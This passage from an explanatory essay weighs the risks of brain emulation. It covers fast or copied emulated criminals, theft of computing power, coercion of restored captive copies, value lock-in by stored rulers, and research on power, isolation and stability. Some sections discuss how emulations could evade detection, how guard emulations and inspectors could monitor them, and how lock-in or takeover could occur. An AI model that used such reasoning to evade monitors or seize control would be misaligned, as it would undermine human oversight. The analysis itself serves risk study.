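| One week, while a company repairs a newly found software flaw | 5 weeks | 19 years |
| A 30-day police inquiry | 5 months | 82 years |

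At a speed-up of 5, the emulated engineer gains about as much as a human plotter would by starting a few months earlier. At a speed-up of 1,000, he could study the flaw for nearly two subjective decades before the company repaired it.

Copying an emulation adds labour but doesn't shorten tasks whose steps must be done in order. Two hundred emulations running at a speed-up of 5 do as much work in a day as one running at 1,000, and they could search a list of computers for weak passwords just as quickly. But the single fast emulation would finish a long piece of reasoning far sooner if each step depended on the one before.

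Thinking time may also be the wrong measure of what an emulation could do. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013), a blog post, describes its writer's earlier view that faster thinking and back-ups would change little, since slow thinking is rarely what keeps people from good ideas. The post says this view undersells emulation, but the observation about slow thinking fits many crimes. To black out a country, the engineer has to learn how its power stations behave, and they respond at their own speed. Breaking into computers depends more on thinking alone, but at a speed-up of 1,000, a reply that takes a tenth of a second would still seem to take 100 seconds.

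### Accomplices who are copies

Most large crimes need helpers. Suppose a plot needs 20 people and each has an 80 per cent chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 join is only about 1 per cent. Twenty fresh copies of one person would tend to decide alike, so the chance that all of them join would be close to 80 per cent. Copying would not help a plotter whose own conscience held him back, because his copies would refuse too.

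The copies would diverge as they had different experiences, and one might eventually go to the police. Shulman thought a copy group could prevent this if its members agreed to be deleted after a short period of work and replaced with fresh copies of the same saved state. Before relying on a saved state, the group could give copies of it psychological tests, put them in staged situations and inspect their software as they ran. Shulman calls a group a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, as ants do for a colony.

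People might accept deletion if they did not regard it as death. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a night of heavy drinking, if a copy made the evening before carries on. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. The survey is weak evidence, because the philosophers risked nothing by answering a question about an imaginary machine. As Shulman admits, it also didn't cover a person who dies so that a sibling copy can live.

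Saved states would also make such a group more productive. Its members could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, start a copy for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer work, the group could save a new state once the emulation had learned what it needed. Suppose a swindler needs eight hours to learn how a bank deals with its customers and an hour to deceive each customer by telephone. A thousand swindlers who each did the preparation would spend 9,000 hours on a thousand customers. An emulated swindler could prepare once and then start a thousand copies, which would take 1,008 hours in total.

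Shulman's most alarming example is a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction, in which whichever strikes first will destroy the other but lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. That loss would be a disaster for a country of ordinary people, but a superorganism could treat it as routine and replace its dead members as it built new computers from what it had captured. Fear of retaliation seems to have helped keep nuclear weapons out of use during the Cold War, but in this example it would not deter the superorganism. However, the surviving tenth would need working factories and power stations to replace the rest, and a nuclear war might destroy both.

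Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote about fast and cheap replication in 1994, answered these arguments in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observed that successful species and organisations enforce shared values within small groups, such as teams or firms, but achieve much less across a nation. Large systems adapt to local circumstances, and finding and removing the resulting differences in values may be expensive. A group that keeps returning to one saved state also loses what its copies learned in different jobs, since there may be no easy way to merge their minds. He also argued that evolution has already fitted people for life in loyal teams, so pushing them further towards total loyalty might weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

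Hanson also thought emulations could get most of the same benefits through property rights, contracts and trade. A person could agree before copying that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay its running costs. This would require people who accept such bargains peacefully, which he considered a much smaller demand than devotion to a group. He conceded that copies of one highly trained worker might fill a range of jobs and find it somewhat easier to cooperate.

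Hanson's reply convincingly rebuts the idea that one copy group would naturally come to run a civilisation. It is less reassuring about misuse, because a plot may need only a few dozen loyal members. About a dozen people carried out Aum Shinrikyo's attacks, and Hanson agrees that loyalty works on that scale.

### Control of the computers

An emulation can act only while it has a computer to run on. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) therefore argues that much of the danger depends on who wins contests over computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over processing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if processing time is easy to steal.

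Theft of computing power matters so much because it could compound. If an emulated hacker took over enough computing power each week to run one more copy of itself, and each copy did the same, there would be 1,024 of them after ten weeks, without any hardware having been bought. If computers were secure, the hacker would have to pay for every copy, so its income would limit the number of copies.

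This kind of growth would be much harder for the first emulations. Their chips would have to be close together because they would exchange signals many times in each second of experience. If a hacker spread an emulation across hijacked home computers, and each of the 10,000 steps in a second of experience waited 20 milliseconds for a message, that second would take 200 seconds to run. The hacker would have to take over large data centres instead, and their owners would probably notice that thousands of chips had stopped doing their usual work. This protection would disappear if later emulations fitted on a few chips.

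Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Sandberg examined how abruptly emulation might arrive. He generated 100,000 random scenarios, each with its own level of necessary detail, budget, trend in computing prices, and dates when the scanning and neuroscience would be ready. In each scenario, emulation arrived when the last requirement was met.

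Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. If computing power came last, $1 million would pay for at most one emulation when the technology arrived, and often for only a small fraction of one. Society would also get plenty of warning, because researchers would already have emulated smaller animals. If neuroscience or scanning came last, computers would have kept improving, so $1 million would most often pay for fewer than 1,000 emulations, but in a long tail of cases for billions. A breakthrough in neuroscience could also come suddenly, after years of no apparent progress.

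Sandberg urges great caution about the predictions, since they mostly combine his own guesses, and he doubts that the most extreme cases are plausible. The model's logic is more useful. It supports the claim that earlier is safer, but only if "earlier" means before computers can run large numbers of emulations. An early emulation could still arrive with a large hardware overhang if it needed unexpectedly little computing power.

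The same logic complicates another suggestion by Eckersley and Sandberg, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them because more emulations would then be ready at the start. A larger initial population would presumably make it harder for copies of one person to dominate. But if the scans are ready before the neuroscience, neuroscience is the last requirement, and Sandberg's model associates that order with sudden arrival and cheap copies. Eckersley and Sandberg call their prediction about scanning first weaker and more dependent on the scenario than their prediction about arriving early.

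Eckersley and Sandberg also ask whether researchers should publish their methods and software. They conclude that openness would make emulation safer if computers can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. One reason might be that published software lets many groups build emulations, which keeps any one group from having them all and lets the groups find each other's mistakes. But if computers are insecure, a thief could use the same software to run any brain scan he stole. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour openness because they see some arguments that computers can be made secure enough.

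*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* includes a scenario called "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a hobby forum about a science-fiction setting. One participant added that if highly competent AI arrived before emulation, it could probably hack or enslave emulations easily. The forum is not an authoritative source, but general AI does seem likely to come first. If it does, an emulation's computer would have to be secure against AI attackers as well as human ones, possibly with help from AI defenders.

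### An economy in which nobody breaks the law

Emulations could also do great harm without anyone committing a crime. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a competitive economy of emulations. Shulman explains that as long as an emulation can earn more than its computer costs to rent, someone can profit by making another copy. The new copies compete for work, which lowers wages, and for computers, which raises rents. Copying stops when wages equal rents, so an emulation earns just enough to keep running. Human workers, who need food and a home, can't live on that wage.

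According to Scientific American, the book predicts that some biological people will survive at the margins on income from investments in emulation companies, while the rest die out. The magazine's writer thinks even this is too optimistic and expects very clever emulations to find a way to take the investment income too. Whether they could depends on the property rights that Eckersley and Sandberg discuss. Emulations that depend on contracts with each other would have some reason to respect everyone's contracts, but a powerful majority can protect its own property and still take a minority's.

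Competition would put pressure on the emulations too. If wages only just cover the cost of running, a group with slightly more productive members can outbid the others for computers. Shulman feared that this pressure would force emulations to adopt changes that made them more productive but also more likely to go insane or change their values. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, had already described how unchecked competition might gradually eliminate everything people value while still producing complex and intelligent organisation. Salamon's explanation, in a talk on joint work with Shulman, is that designers might be able to build job skills without the other traits that accompany them in humans. For example, they might keep an accountant's skill with figures but leave out her love of music because it earns nothing.

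Governments could limit copying by law, but Shulman expected a country that did so to fall behind. He reported that standard economic models suggest cheap emulations might double the size of an economy every few weeks or less. If one country's economy doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and a rival that had banned copying would soon be unable to resist that country. These growth rates assume that factories, mines and power stations can expand as fast as the number of workers, which seems doubtful.

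Wages and rents matter more here than speed-up. An emulation that costs $40,000 an hour to run would not replace an accountant, however fast it thought. If running costs fell below human wages, employers would replace people with copies even at a speed-up of 1, and the same pressures would appear.

### Rule by stored minds

Even a dictator with complete control of a country eventually dies, and his successors may want something different. His officials may also change their minds or only pretend to obey. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued that advanced AI could remove these sources of change and let an institution pursue the same aims for millions of years or longer, which they call lock-in.

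Their argument begins with a computer's ability to store a detailed record of someone's values, which could be an emulation of the person, and to correct errors by comparing several copies. Suppose that any one item in a copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted in a year, and that a custodian compares the copies annually and trusts the majority. With three copies, the chance that the item is corrupted in most of them is about 3 in a million. With 11 copies, it is less than 1 in a quadrillion. These figures assume that errors are independent, so they don't cover a war that destroyed every data centre.

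The institution would then need loyal staff. Shulman had already described how copies of one saved state could fill an army, a civil service and a police force, and how fresh copies could replace them before their views drifted. There might be one such copy for every other resident. He noted that these copies could uphold a liberal democratic constitution as easily as they could maintain "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings would be likely to interrupt a well-designed institution of this kind.

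If a government restored its founder from a copy saved 200 years earlier, he would know nothing of what had happened since. Someone would have to brief him, and whoever wrote the briefing would influence his decisions. If he stayed awake to learn for himself, his values might change. The government could brief several copies separately and compare their answers, but it would still have to choose what to tell them. Hanson's point about lost learning also applies, because a government that kept restoring old minds might adapt badly, and any rivals it had not already eliminated could take advantage.

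Lock-in depends on saving and restoring minds, which would work just as well if they ran at human speed or slower. Running one emulation continuously would cost about $350 million a year. A rich state could afford that for its founder, but a police force of emulations would be far beyond its means.

### Stolen copies and forced labour

Emulated people could be victims of misuse as well as perpetrators. Gizmodo, a technology news site, reports Sandberg's concerns about people illegally copying emulated minds, or editing or erasing them in an instant, and about who would own a brain scan. Shulman expected an unprecedented incentive to pirate emulations, because their labour would make up a much larger share of business costs than any software does today. Someone who stole a copy of an expert engineer would get a worker for the price of running her, and the original might never find out.

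A stolen copy could refuse to work, but her captor could restart her from the same saved state and try a different lie or threat. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of persuading her, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 300 attempts would work. If each attempt took an hour of her subjective time, 300 consecutive attempts would take two and a half days at a speed-up of 5 and 18 minutes at a speed-up of 1,000. An automated captor with enough computers could make all 300 attempts at once, then save the version that agreed and copy her repeatedly.

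This weakens the hope that emulations would be safe because they inherit human motives. The engineer might be a decent person who would refuse to damage a power station in 99 conversations out of 100, but her captor would need her to agree only once. A criminal who wants a human expert's help rarely gets more than a few chances to ask, because the expert remembers the first approach and can warn others. Restoring the engineer erases that memory, so she can't warn anyone. The attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, though, and some people might refuse in all 300.

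Speed would also make captivity worse. If the police took 30 days to find a stolen emulation running at a speed-up of 1,000, she would experience 82 years of captivity. Gizmodo raises the question of whether an emulation should have a right to live in real time, so that it can interact properly with the rest of society. Such a right would shorten her captivity only if her captor respected it, which is unlikely. But it would give inspectors a reason to look for computers that run people too fast.

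Protecting emulations from mistreatment can conflict with protecting everyone else from the emulations. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) holds that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating dangerous systems and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Shulman's loyalty tests involve deceiving copies and then deleting them. Salamon compares the careful testing of emulations to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that guards could watch any inmate, and allows that moral objections might rule out such methods, though a captor without those objections could still use them.

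### Whether an attacker would stand out

Wong is almost certain that emulations will not take over or destroy the world. He argues that someone intent on destruction would "light up like a beacon" because of their electricity use and suspicious purchases of computer hardware, which would give a justice system time to act. He makes an exception for attackers inside the world's few very large data centres, but says these are constantly monitored.

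For the first emulations, he is probably right. If an emulation needs 20,000 chips of about 700 watts each, it will draw 14 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is enough for more than 10,000 American homes. At that size, by one forecast, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations. A private attacker could not easily hide such a purchase, but a government or a large computing company could, since it would already have the chips and the electricity supply.

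Later emulations might be harder to find. Sandberg combined his scenarios with historical improvements in the energy efficiency of computers. In most, the first emulation used much more energy than a living brain, and in some it used more electricity than the world produced in 2010. But if neuroscience was the last requirement to be met, and was met late, emulations could run on very little power. One that used a kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater, would not show up in electricity records. Wong's argument also fails if the attacker steals processing time, because the bill and the purchase records would then belong to someone else.

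Speed-up matters because detection takes time. If an electricity company noticed the extra demand after a month, an attacker running at 5 times human speed would have had the equivalent of five months to work, and the police might well arrive before the attack was ready. At 1,000 times human speed, the attacker would have had 82 years. Only a month would have passed for any physical work, so an alarm could come in time to stop a weapon that took a year to build but too late to stop an attack on computers.

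Wong also argues that motivation fades. He finds it hard to believe that anyone could stay angry enough to pursue the destruction of humanity for hundreds or thousands of years. If the emulation runs without interruption, this restraint grows with its speed. A plot that takes one calendar year would require a thousand years of anger at a speed-up of 1,000, but only five years at a speed-up of 5, and plenty of people have stayed angry that long.

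Restoring a saved state would remove most of this protection. The emulated engineer could save himself on the day he was angriest, work for a week, write down what he had learned and restart from the save. Each new copy would start as angry as the last, with better notes. He would have to want to stay angry, and he might change his mind during one of those weeks. But someone else who controlled the computer could restart him without asking.

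### Emulations as guards

If some emulations are dangerous, others could watch them. The forum contributor who in 2010 proposed emulating a thousand carefully chosen people relied on the decent majority to restrain the rest. How well this works depends on whom the builders copy. Suppose five inspectors each have a 50 per cent chance of noticing a hidden plan. If they are different people who judge independently, the chance that they all miss it is about 3 per cent. Five copies of one inspector would tend to overlook the same things, so the chance would be closer to 50 per cent.

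Human inspectors could help monitor emulations running at low speed but not at high speed. An emulation that ran at five times human speed and was awake two-thirds of the time would produce 80 hours of activity each day, enough to occupy ten people working eight-hour shifts. At 1,000 times human speed, monitoring it would take 2,000 people. In practice, only other emulations or AI could keep up, and they would need the same abilities that made the monitored emulation dangerous.

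Shulman suggested that such guards could help hostile states trust each other. Each side would contribute copies to a joint team that inspected every country for forbidden weapons or research. The team would run inside a published program that protected its members from tampering, and each member could independently raise the alarm. The team's messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. After an inspection, the operators would restore the team from a copy saved before the inspection, which would erase any military secrets it had seen. This could reduce the risk of a race to build dangerous technology, but a state that broke into the program could use the inspectors as spies, and Eckersley and Sandberg treat the necessary computer security as an open question.

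### The value of a lead

Salamon imagines a careful project with a four-year lead. A speed-up of 1,000 would turn that lead into 4,000 years of thinking time, and a speed-up of 5 would turn it into 20 years. She takes the length of the lead from the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before anyone else. A hundred teams could work through the 4,000 years in turn, so that no one would have to work for thousands of years. Each team would start from a fresh copy, read the previous team's results and work for 40 years.

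The researchers would have more time to think than to experiment. At a speed-up of 1,000, their computers would seem to run 1,000 times slower, so an experiment that took a day of computing would seem to take 2.7 years. Theory would benefit most from the lead, while work that required testing large AI systems would gain little. Salamon points out that emulated researchers could also design more advanced AI faster than human researchers, so the project would need to keep its own members from doing so.

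Even 20 years could be valuable because AI safety research is a young field, but a rival with a large human staff might achieve as much. Many copies could work in parallel at either speed if the project could afford them.

The careful project would also have to keep its lead. Soviet spies inside the American bomb project helped shorten the four years Salamon mentions, and emulation software would be much easier to steal than a bomb factory. If a rival stole the software and a few brain scans after six months, the careful project would have a lead of 500 subjective years at a speed-up of 1,000, or two and a half years at a speed-up of 5. After that, the rival's copies would gain time as quickly as the project's, if the rival had enough computers to run them.

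## Studies of power, isolation and mental illness: would an emulated person stay stable

An emulation can be dangerous because other people steal it or force it to work. It might also become dangerous by itself, if power, loneliness or a fault in the copy changed the emulated person. Nobody has studied an emulated person, so the nearest evidence comes from students who briefly controlled other people's money, rulers, prisoners and volunteers sealed in a mock spacecraft. Some of this evidence applies to emulations much better than the rest.

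### Real power over small sums

Observing powerful people is a poor way to learn whether power corrupts, because corrupt people may be more eager to seek it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided this problem by assigning power at random. They recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and made 162 of them leaders, who decided how to divide money between themselves and followers in the same room. The followers had no say. Each leader had either one or three followers and chose from either three or four ways to divide the money. The default option paid the leader slightly more than the follower, and another evened out the shares. The remaining, selfish options took six points from the followers for every five the leader gained.

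Leaders with one follower and three options had a 39 per cent chance of choosing selfishly. The chance was 61 per cent for leaders with more followers, 59 per cent for those with more options and 78 per cent for those with both.

In a second experiment, the researchers first asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. About 81 per cent chose the default, 16 per cent the even split and 3 per cent the selfish option. The researchers announced these results before play began. The 168 leaders then made five decisions in each of three stages. Seventy-two of them, chosen at random, gained two more followers in the second stage and a very profitable selfish option in the third. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

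| Stage | Most the leader could gain by selfishness, with extra power | Loss to each follower | Chance of five selfish decisions out of five, with extra power | Same chance without extra power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before any extra power) | 50 points | 60 points | 20 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 2 (three followers) | 50 points | 20 points | 25 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 3 (three followers and a fourth option) | 150 points | 60 points | 39 per cent | 15 per cent |

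Most leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose selfishly. Among those who said this, 47 per cent of leaders without extra power and 19 per cent of leaders with it kept to that standard throughout the last two stages.

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, but their design allows a simpler explanation, that the leaders had not changed and may have been responding to a better offer. In the second stage, a selfish leader took the same amount from three people instead of one, so each victim lost a third as much. In the third stage, the possible gain tripled, and the leaders without extra power never received such an offer. This explanation is no more comforting, because it means that people with the same wishes do more harm once they can, as the limitation claim predicts.

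Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire began less selfishly, but the researchers found no sign that extra power affected them less than it affected others. The effect of power was stronger in leaders with more testosterone in their saliva, though the researchers only measured the hormone, so it may not be the cause. Still, an emulation's builders would have to choose the hormone levels in its simulated body. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) used a similar game in *Does power corrupt the mind?* and found that leaders with more followers also relied less on principle when they reasoned about moral problems.

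The leaders in the second experiment were about 21 years old, played anonymously and took home $59 on average. They faced no punishment and held power for a single session. The closest parallel is an emulation that could take a little from each of a great many people it would never meet. An emulation might gain far more than the leaders did and have much longer to get used to taking from others.

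### Remembered power

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) reported that the effect of power depends on a person's moral identity, meaning how important being fair, caring and generous is to their sense of self. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, the researchers asked some participants to write about a time they had felt powerful and others to write about an ordinary day. In one test, 102 undergraduates could each take up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but if the students together took too many, nobody could win.

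Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5. If this holds for emulations, builders who choose a person with a strong moral identity would have less to fear from giving her power, and she might even behave better with it.

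The result on moral identity conflicts with the finding that honest leaders had no special protection. Both could be right, since honesty and moral identity are different traits. But Bendahan's leaders had real power over real money, while the undergraduates only remembered having power, and asking people to recall power has turned out to be an unreliable way to study it.

A well-known 2006 paper reported that remembering having power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records one failed replication with nearly 3,000 participants, which found a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.77 in the original. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) reported mixed results for another experiment from the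 same paper, with an overall estimate compatible with no effect.

A third replication attempt separated power over others from freedom from other people's influence, which a fast emulation might have well before it had power over anyone. The original 2009 study found that both made people more inclined to pursue rewards. *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”*, with 295 participants, did not find this. In the replication, people thinking about power over others stereotyped less than people thinking about personal freedom, but neither group differed reliably from people who thought about neither one.

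Lammers, Dubois and colleagues ran four experiments for *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*. The effects of recalling a time when one had power shrank or reversed when people found it hard to think of an example. This might explain some of the failures to replicate. It also makes the recall method a worse guide to emulations, which would not need to search their memories for a time when they had power.

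Reviews that combine many studies have also reached mixed conclusions. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 48 papers covering 14,871 people and found that a temporary sense of power had no significant overall effect on helpful behaviour, although the effect varied with how visible the behaviour was to others. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples and found that power was associated with more unethical behaviour, while status, the respect a person receives from others, was associated with less. A review of more than 400 studies, described in *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), concluded that power intensifies people's emotions and existing traits.

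Zhang and Wei's result is the most troubling of these for emulation. Human leaders usually have some power and some status, and the wish to keep people's respect may restrain them. An emulation could have power without respect if it controlled a great deal of money or machinery while many people refused to regard it as a person.

### Rulers who died in office

If rulers had back-ups, their deaths would no longer bring political change, and past deaths suggest how much that would matter. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident after the Second World War. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy, so a change in growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. They found that growth rose in some countries and fell in others. The effect was strongest where few institutions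 limited the leader's power, and they found little sign of it in democracies.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, looked at 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014. The regime survived in roughly nine cases out of ten. The dictator's party, family or officers usually chose a successor, and very few of the deaths led to democracy.

Both findings fit what happened in China. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, the Communist Party stayed in power, but within a few years his successors had reversed much of his economic policy. Mortality is therefore a weak restraint on dictatorship but a stronger one on a particular dictator's project, good or bad. An emulated ruler could keep such a project going unless a coup, election or war ended it first.

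We can't tell from the records whether the prospect of dying makes rulers more careful. An old ruler may take fewer risks because he wants a quiet end, or more because he won't face the consequences. A ruler who expected to live for centuries might be more prudent because he would have to live with the results of his decisions. He would also have more reason to hold on to power, and nobody has data on which effect would be stronger.

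### Whether very able people are less stable

AISafety.info gives another reason to doubt that a more capable emulation would stay sane: people with very high IQs have a higher risk of psychological disorders. If natural differences in ability already bring instability, a far larger increase might bring much more.

The best-known support for this comes from *High intelligence* (2018), in which Karpinski and colleagues surveyed 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2 per cent on an intelligence test. About 27 per cent said that a doctor had diagnosed them with a mood disorder such as depression, and 20 per cent reported an anxiety disorder. The researchers compared these with national figures of around 10 per cent for each.

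Williams and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders*, using data from UK Biobank, a large health study of middle-aged and older volunteers. They compared about 16,000 people who scored exceptionally high on its cognitive tests with more than 230,000 who scored closer to average. The high scorers had about 30 per cent lower odds of general anxiety and of post-traumatic stress disorder, and did not differ reliably in the other mental disorders. They did have more allergies, which Karpinski and colleagues had also reported.

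Differences in how the studies found their participants can explain most of the disagreement. Only a small minority of highly intelligent people join Mensa. Some join because they feel out of place and want company, and others know their scores only because a psychologist tested them during a difficult childhood. Suppose 10 per cent of highly intelligent people have a mood disorder, the same as everyone else, but those who have one are 3.3 times as likely to join Mensa and answer the survey. About 27 per cent of the answers would then come from people with a mood disorder, even though high intelligence did not raise their risk.

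UK Biobank recruited volunteers without regard to their intelligence and tested them afterwards, so this kind of selection can't easily explain its result. But only about 1 in 20 of the people invited took part, and they were healthier than the population as a whole. This would hide a real link between intelligence and illness only if illness kept very able people away more than others, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

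High ability therefore probably doesn't make people unstable. But the Biobank result doesn't show that enhancement would be safe, because Williams and colleagues compared people who had grown up with different abilities, each in a brain that had developed as a whole. They didn't study adults whose intelligence had been raised. Running an emulation faster also doesn't make it more intelligent, and the strain of living at a different speed from other people is more like isolation.

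### Living at a different speed

Fast emulations might find ordinary people hard to deal with, as AISafety.info also points out. To an emulation with a speed-up of 5, a friend who speaks 150 words a minute would seem to speak one word every two seconds. Conversation would be tedious, but the two could exchange letters comfortably. At a speed-up of 1,000, each word would seem to take nearly seven minutes.

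An emulation could slow down to human speed to talk with its friends. If it did this for an hour a day and ran at a speed-up of 5 for the other 23 hours, nearly five days would pass for the emulation between conversations. At a speed-up of 1,000, the gap would be more than two and a half years, so it would lose touch with its friends even though they heard from it every day.

Kaba and colleagues (2014), in *Solitary Confinement and Risk of Self-Harm Among Jail Inmates*, studied nearly 245,000 admissions to New York City's jails. Only 7.3 per cent of the admissions included any time in solitary confinement, but they accounted for more than half of all acts of self-harm. These figures may overstate how much isolation damages the mind, because guards may isolate people who are already disturbed, and some prisoners hurt themselves to get out of the cell.

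A study for Colorado's prison system (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2010) followed men for a year and found less harm than its designers had expected. Men in solitary had many symptoms at the start, but most did not get worse, and some improved. Critics objected that men in the comparison group had also spent time in isolation and that the questionnaires may have missed a good deal. Together, the prison studies suggest that isolation seriously harms some people, particularly the already vulnerable, and that others endure it for a year without breaking down.

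A prisoner in solitary confinement also suffers from a bare cell, the loss of control over his day and often hostile guards. A captive emulation might face all of these conditions, but one with interesting work, a simulated garden and the right to pause itself would face none of them.

Mars-500 is a better comparison for an emulation that works willingly. From June 2010 to November 2011, six men lived in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow for 520 days, the length of a journey to Mars and back. For much of that time, the organisers delayed messages to and from mission control by several minutes, as distance would on a real voyage. Basner and colleagues (2014) monitored the crew's sleep and gave them weekly questionnaires.

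The organisers had chosen all six men for their health and suitability, but the men reacted very differently. Two showed no disturbance or distress in 17 months. One reported symptoms of depression, usually slight, in 93 per cent of the weeks. The two most stressed and exhausted men accounted for 85 per cent of the conflicts the crew reported, and one of them developed lasting insomnia.

The crew reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with each other. Fast emulations might come to resent their supervisors in the same way, since they would have companions at their own speed, while the supervisors would be slow, distant and absent from their daily life. But six men are a very small sample. They also knew when the mission would end and could have quit, whereas an emulation might not know when its situation would end or be able to leave.

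### Faults that build up slowly

A faulty copy might make an emulation unstable even in pleasant surroundings and good company. A gross error would be obvious at once, because the emulation would not speak or would have seizures. Errors in the learning rules, which no brain scan reveals directly, are more worrying.

Long-term drug treatment shows how such an error might work. A drug that alters how cells respond to a chemical signal has an immediate effect and also changes what the brain learns while the drug is present. Some treatments for Parkinson's disease, for example, imitate dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn from rewards. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 patients and found compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour in about 17 per cent of those taking these drugs, compared with 7 per cent of those who were not. The patients still had their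 memories and manner of speaking, and a short conversation might have revealed nothing unusual.

A small bias in a learning rule could have a similar effect. Suppose that the connections which make a person hesitate before a risk weakened by 0.1 per cent a day more than they should. Nobody would notice after a week, but after a year the connections would have lost about 31 per cent of their strength. An emulation running at five times normal speed would reach that point in 73 days. Real brains have ways of correcting such imbalances, which an accurate model would reproduce, so the loss might stop well short of this. But builders might get the correcting mechanisms wrong too.

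Patients often improve when a doctor lowers the dose. But if builders found and fixed the faulty rule in an emulation, the connections that had formed under it would remain. Restoring an early saved copy would remove them, along with everything the person had learned since.

Ordinary experience also changes people, so the fault is hard to recognise. An emulation that became reckless after a year might have a bad learning rule, or she might have concluded that caution had wasted much of her life. Researchers could check by starting several copies of the same person and giving them quite different years. If all of them became reckless, the fault would probably lie in the model. The evidence would be stronger if copies of several different people all drifted in the same direction.

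### Whom to copy first

People react very differently to power and isolation, so choosing a suitable person to emulate seems an obvious precaution. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose a selection procedure based partly on how NASA chose its first astronauts and how doctors select patients for experimental transplants.

The researchers would advertise worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65. They would first reject anyone with a serious brain injury, a conviction for violence or certain diagnoses, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and narcissistic personality disorder. They would then give psychological tests, made long and tedious so that half-hearted applicants would drop out. The remaining candidates would live with each other and the researchers for as long as the project's resources allowed, so that the researchers could observe their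 daily behavior and the candidates would have time to change their minds. Members of the research team and their relatives could not apply, because they might feel obliged to volunteer.

Feygin and colleagues would ideally like the first person emulated to be compassionate, averse to conflict, little interested in power and experienced in AI research. They would prefer to copy a team of AI safety researchers at once, in case one emulation behaved badly.

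Some of these criteria work against each other. Someone who dislikes conflict and likes to help might also be easier for a captor to persuade. Feygin and colleagues favour people who value stimulation, which they define as excitement, novelty and challenge, because such people tend to be satisfied with their lives, but these people may also be more willing to take risks.

Volunteers are likely to be unusually willing to take risks, because the scanning methods that researchers expect to work first would destroy the brain, with no assurance that the copy will wake up sane. Feygin and colleagues plan lifelong care for the person scanned, which assumes that she survives. A contributor to an online forum worried that the first emulations would be copies of risk-takers, who would also be less careful about altering their own minds.

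Suppose, for example, that 1 person in 10 is reckless and that reckless people are 20 times as likely to volunteer. About 69 per cent of the volunteers will be reckless. Even if screening then rejects nine out of ten of the reckless volunteers and nobody else, 18 per cent of those who pass will be reckless, compared with 10 per cent if people were chosen at random.

But people who are willing to risk their own lives aren't necessarily reckless with other people's. People who donate a kidney to a stranger, for example, accept a danger for somebody else's benefit. Someone with a few months to live loses little through a destructive scan, so her consent is little evidence of an appetite for risk. Another participant in the forum discussion suggested using people who had arranged to have their brains frozen at death. The contributor who had raised the worry noted that people keen on emulation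 also tend to be concerned about AI safety, though someone else doubted this was true of the average enthusiast. Builders could reduce the bias by recruiting enthusiasts who do have that concern, or by approaching suitable people who had not thought of applying.

Good screening also needs tests that predict how people will behave when they have power. Lamprinakos, a marketing researcher who worked on a 2024 study of power and cheating, advises finding out what people think about behaving ethically before giving them power, because power can increase or decrease cheating depending on those thoughts. But in Bendahan's study, leaders had told the researchers what a responsible leader should do, and most of those who received extra power later did something else. Candidates who live with the people choosing among them also have a strong reason to behave well, so their behaviour during selection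 may not show how they would use power.

### Values outside the conditions that formed them

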